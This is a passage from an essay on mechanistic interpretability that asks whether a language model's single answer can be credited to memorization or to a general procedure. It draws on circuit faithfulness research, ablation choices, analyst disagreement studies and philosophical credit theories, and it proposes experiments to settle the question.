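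### Results that depend on the experiment

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior when they ablate everything else. For the names task, a common measure compares the margins between the two names:

faithfulness = margin with only the circuit intact ÷ margin of the full model

The best-known circuit for this task, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, originally scored 87 percent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the circuit's score could rise above 100 percent or fall below zero after apparently minor changes to the method. These included cutting single connections instead of whole components, and replacing activations with those from one other prompt instead of an average over many.

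An average score can also hide large errors on single prompts. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit looks 100 percent faithful, but it scores 75 percent on the first prompt and 200 percent on the second. Miller and colleagues found this kind of variation in the real circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent.

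Even when researchers know exactly how a network works, different tests can give different answers about which parts of it count as doing the task. Miller and colleagues examined this with tiny transformers whose weights came from a written program instead of training. One of these transformers computes what share of the characters so far are *x*'s. It has a connection that carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't.

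A similar choice affects any attempt to separate recall from computation. Suppose a network has an internal signal that marks a sum as familiar. If researchers patch in activations from another familiar sum, the signal remains, and they can find out how the network retrieves this stored answer rather than another. Patching in activations from a new sum also removes the signal, so they can find out why the network retrieved a stored answer at all, as well as why it retrieved this one.

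The size of the problem varies. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that some circuits for completing code documentation scored zero under mean ablation, while a circuit for the same task in another model scored 0.92. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports that in a protein model, the choice of comparison input affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the most systematic test. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same account. He ran 15,840 combinations of published methods and settings on GPT-2 small and the names task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and he turned each circuit into a short standard statement. The most common statement (41 percent) attributed the behavior to components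 spread across the early layers, and the next (28 percent) attributed it to a few components in the late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73 percent of the time.

When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same performance measure, they still disagreed 59 percent of the time. When he compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they pointed to, they disagreed 27 percent of the time. He also found almost no agreement in what the circuits did, so he rejects the idea that they are one mechanism in different forms. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, perhaps too few to do the task, and such circuits could easily behave differently from larger ones. His results therefore don't directly refute Bayat Makou and colleagues, who studied other models and another task.

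### When mechanisms share parts

Even a perfect method might not be able to identify which of two mechanisms produced an answer if one works through the other. In *Reason to Rote*, memorized answers depended partly on the general procedure's intermediate results. Liu and Lu could not sort neurons cleanly into two groups.

Two mechanisms can share neurons and still be distinguishable. After training, Liu and Lu replaced the ReLU activation function in their networks with one that squares its input. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or improved, while the networks reproduced fewer of the false labels. The rule and the stored labels used many of the same neurons, but the change affected them differently, which is a reason to treat them as separate mechanisms.

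Dividing credit is harder when one mechanism changes the strength of the other. Suppose a rule activates a neuron to a level of 4, and the neuron passes this on to the correct answer with a weight of 1. Training on this particular sum then raises the weight to 2, so the neuron contributes 8 points. Removing the memorized change would lower that contribution by 4 points and removing the rule would lower it by 8, which together exceed the 8 points being divided. Shapley values would give the rule 6 points and the memorized change 2, but no part of the network contributes those 2 points separately.

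### No answer key

Researchers can't check an attribution method against natural answers, because nobody knows which mechanism produced them. They use planted mechanisms instead, such as false labels, backdoors or quirky characters. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from earlier in the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the researchers' method then detected the difference in all six.

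This is good evidence that their tests can distinguish copying from recall when the two are separate. But a method could pass every test of this kind and still fail on natural answers, where there is no cue and the mechanisms may overlap.

Agreement between methods doesn't solve the problem either, since several methods could all miss the same redundant cause. Untrained networks provide a more useful check, since a method that finds an algorithm for the names task in random weights must be wrong. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps fail this check, but passing it would not show that a method gives correct results on a trained network.

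### Remembering 7 × 8

People also have more than one way to get an answer. Someone asked for 7 × 8 may remember that it is 56, though she could also work it out. Or she may remember that 7 × 7 is 49 and add 7. In that case, neither "she remembered it" nor "she worked it out" is a full description, but we can still say exactly what she did.

Credit theories don't require us to choose between a person's memory and her ability to add. Sosa and Greco give credit to the person, and both abilities belong to her. Sosa's reply about the quarterback and Greco's account of testimony even allow several people to share credit for one success. Greco's 2004 definition has trouble with overdetermination, but it only requires her ability to be an important part of the causes.

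The demand for a single mechanism therefore comes from wanting to know something else, such as whether she understands multiplication, rather than from these theories. A teacher could test her understanding better by asking her for 7 × 18. A teacher who wants to know what she did this time can ask her, but people are sometimes wrong about how they reached an answer. A language model's written reasoning can be wrong in the same way, though researchers can also record everything that happened inside the network.

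### The case for better tools

That complete record is the best reason to think that a single answer can be attributed to a mechanism. Current tests may leave rival explanations standing only because they are too easy to pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest two requirements for people who think an explanation should be unique: it should account for all of the network's states, and researchers should give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Many of the 85 XOR circuits would probably fail the second requirement, since they ignore neurons that may matter in the intact network.

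Tools for finding circuits are also becoming more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that small changes to the examples used to find a circuit don't change the circuit. A stable method could still find the same wrong circuit every time.

The most useful experiment would be to train many copies of a model and randomly decide which copies see each test question, how often and at what stage of training. All the copies would also learn the general procedure from other questions. A copy that never saw a question can't have recalled its answer, so any method that classifies the answer as recalled is wrong. For copies that did see the question, researchers could only compare rates. Recall should be more common in copies that saw it hundreds of times before learning the procedure than in copies that saw it once at the end of training. The case for better tools would be much stronger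 if methods passed both tests on correct answers and gave the same results in individual cases, and much weaker if they did no better than chance even in copies that had clearly memorized the question.

### Credit as a share, relative to a contrast

Perhaps a single answer has a correct attribution only after someone specifies which other answer it is being compared with. The Texas step helps explain why a model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but not why it said "Austin" rather than "Texas", which depends on the word "capital". Credit could also be a matter of degree. Mueller notes that Lewis later extended his theory to cover influence on how or when an event happens, as well as whether it happens. On this view, giving memory 4 points and the rule 3 is a good attribution, as long as everyone knows that the points are shares of the margin over a particular rival answer.

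Miller and colleagues support the first half of this view. They argue that no circuit is the best one for a set of prompts until researchers specify the ablation and the metric. They don't propose dividing credit for single answers, so the full view is a possible extension of theirs.

Mahale's results are a problem for the view that naming a contrast is enough to settle the attribution. Fixing only the comparison prompts left 71 percent of pairs in disagreement, and fixing only the type of ablation left 70 percent. Fixing every choice at once would help, but we might then learn little about the model beyond that one experiment. To test the view, several teams could agree on a contrast in advance, calculate the shares for the same answers by different methods, and use them to predict how far the margin will fall if each mechanism becomes 10 percent weaker. If the shares agreed and the predictions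 were accurate, the shares would be useful even if no one could call them uniquely correct. Large disagreements would suggest that naming a contrast is not enough.

### Credit for kinds of answers

It may be possible to show that a model recalls a third of its answers to some kind of question without showing which third. Similarly, doctors can establish that smoking causes a certain share of lung cancers without being able to say which patients would have stayed healthy if they hadn't smoked. Much of the best evidence in this area, including the averages from causal tracing and the drop in accuracy on altered riddles, describes a set of answers without showing how the model produced any particular one.

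*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates (ways of phrasing a task) activate different circuits, and mentions a proposal to study circuits for templates instead of whole tasks. Its own conclusion is more pessimistic, because nobody can test every template. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which circuits for single prompts fell into recurring families. Someone could use these results to argue that credit belongs only to kinds of answers, though none of these researchers claims this.

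The main difficulty is choosing which kind of question to group an answer under. The Dallas question is about capitals, needs two facts and may be in the training data, and the model might recall a different share of answers in each of these groups. If researchers narrow the group until every answer in it has the same mechanism, they are attributing single answers after all.

The experiment with known exposure would help here too. Within one template, some copies of the model would have seen a given question and others would not. If researchers could use internal measurements to reliably distinguish these copies on each question, there would be more to learn about an answer than its kind. If the measurements differed between templates but not between exposed and unexposed questions, attributing kinds of answers to mechanisms, rather than individual answers, might be the best anyone could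 do.

### When the question has no answer

Finally, "Was it memory or the rule?" may be a bad question whenever the two share parts. In the example with the doubled weight, one neuron made one contribution and we know every number involved, so no further discovery could attribute the 8 points to memory or the rule alone. Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they describe a model's behavior as the product of many competing and partly redundant mechanisms. But they still consider the circuits they found to be meaningful, and they are discussing tasks, not single answers.

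This view is convincing for some answers but not all. Liu and Lu's change of activation function suggests that two mechanisms can be distinguishable even when they use the same neurons. In a case of preemption, only one mechanism contributed to the answer, even if the two share earlier parts.

Researchers could test how far the problem extends by controlling how many neurons memorized answers share with the general procedure. They could first train a network in which certain memorized answers can change only a reserved group of neurons, then switch that group off to measure how much the stored answers contributed. In further networks, they could let the same answers change more and more of the neurons that the general procedure uses, and check each time whether different methods still gave the same attribution. If the methods suddenly stopped agreeing at some level of overlap, that would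 show where the question stops having an answer, or at least where current methods can no longer find it. If they still agreed at the level of overlap found in ordinary networks, shared neurons would be a much weaker reason to doubt that a single answer has one correct attribution.
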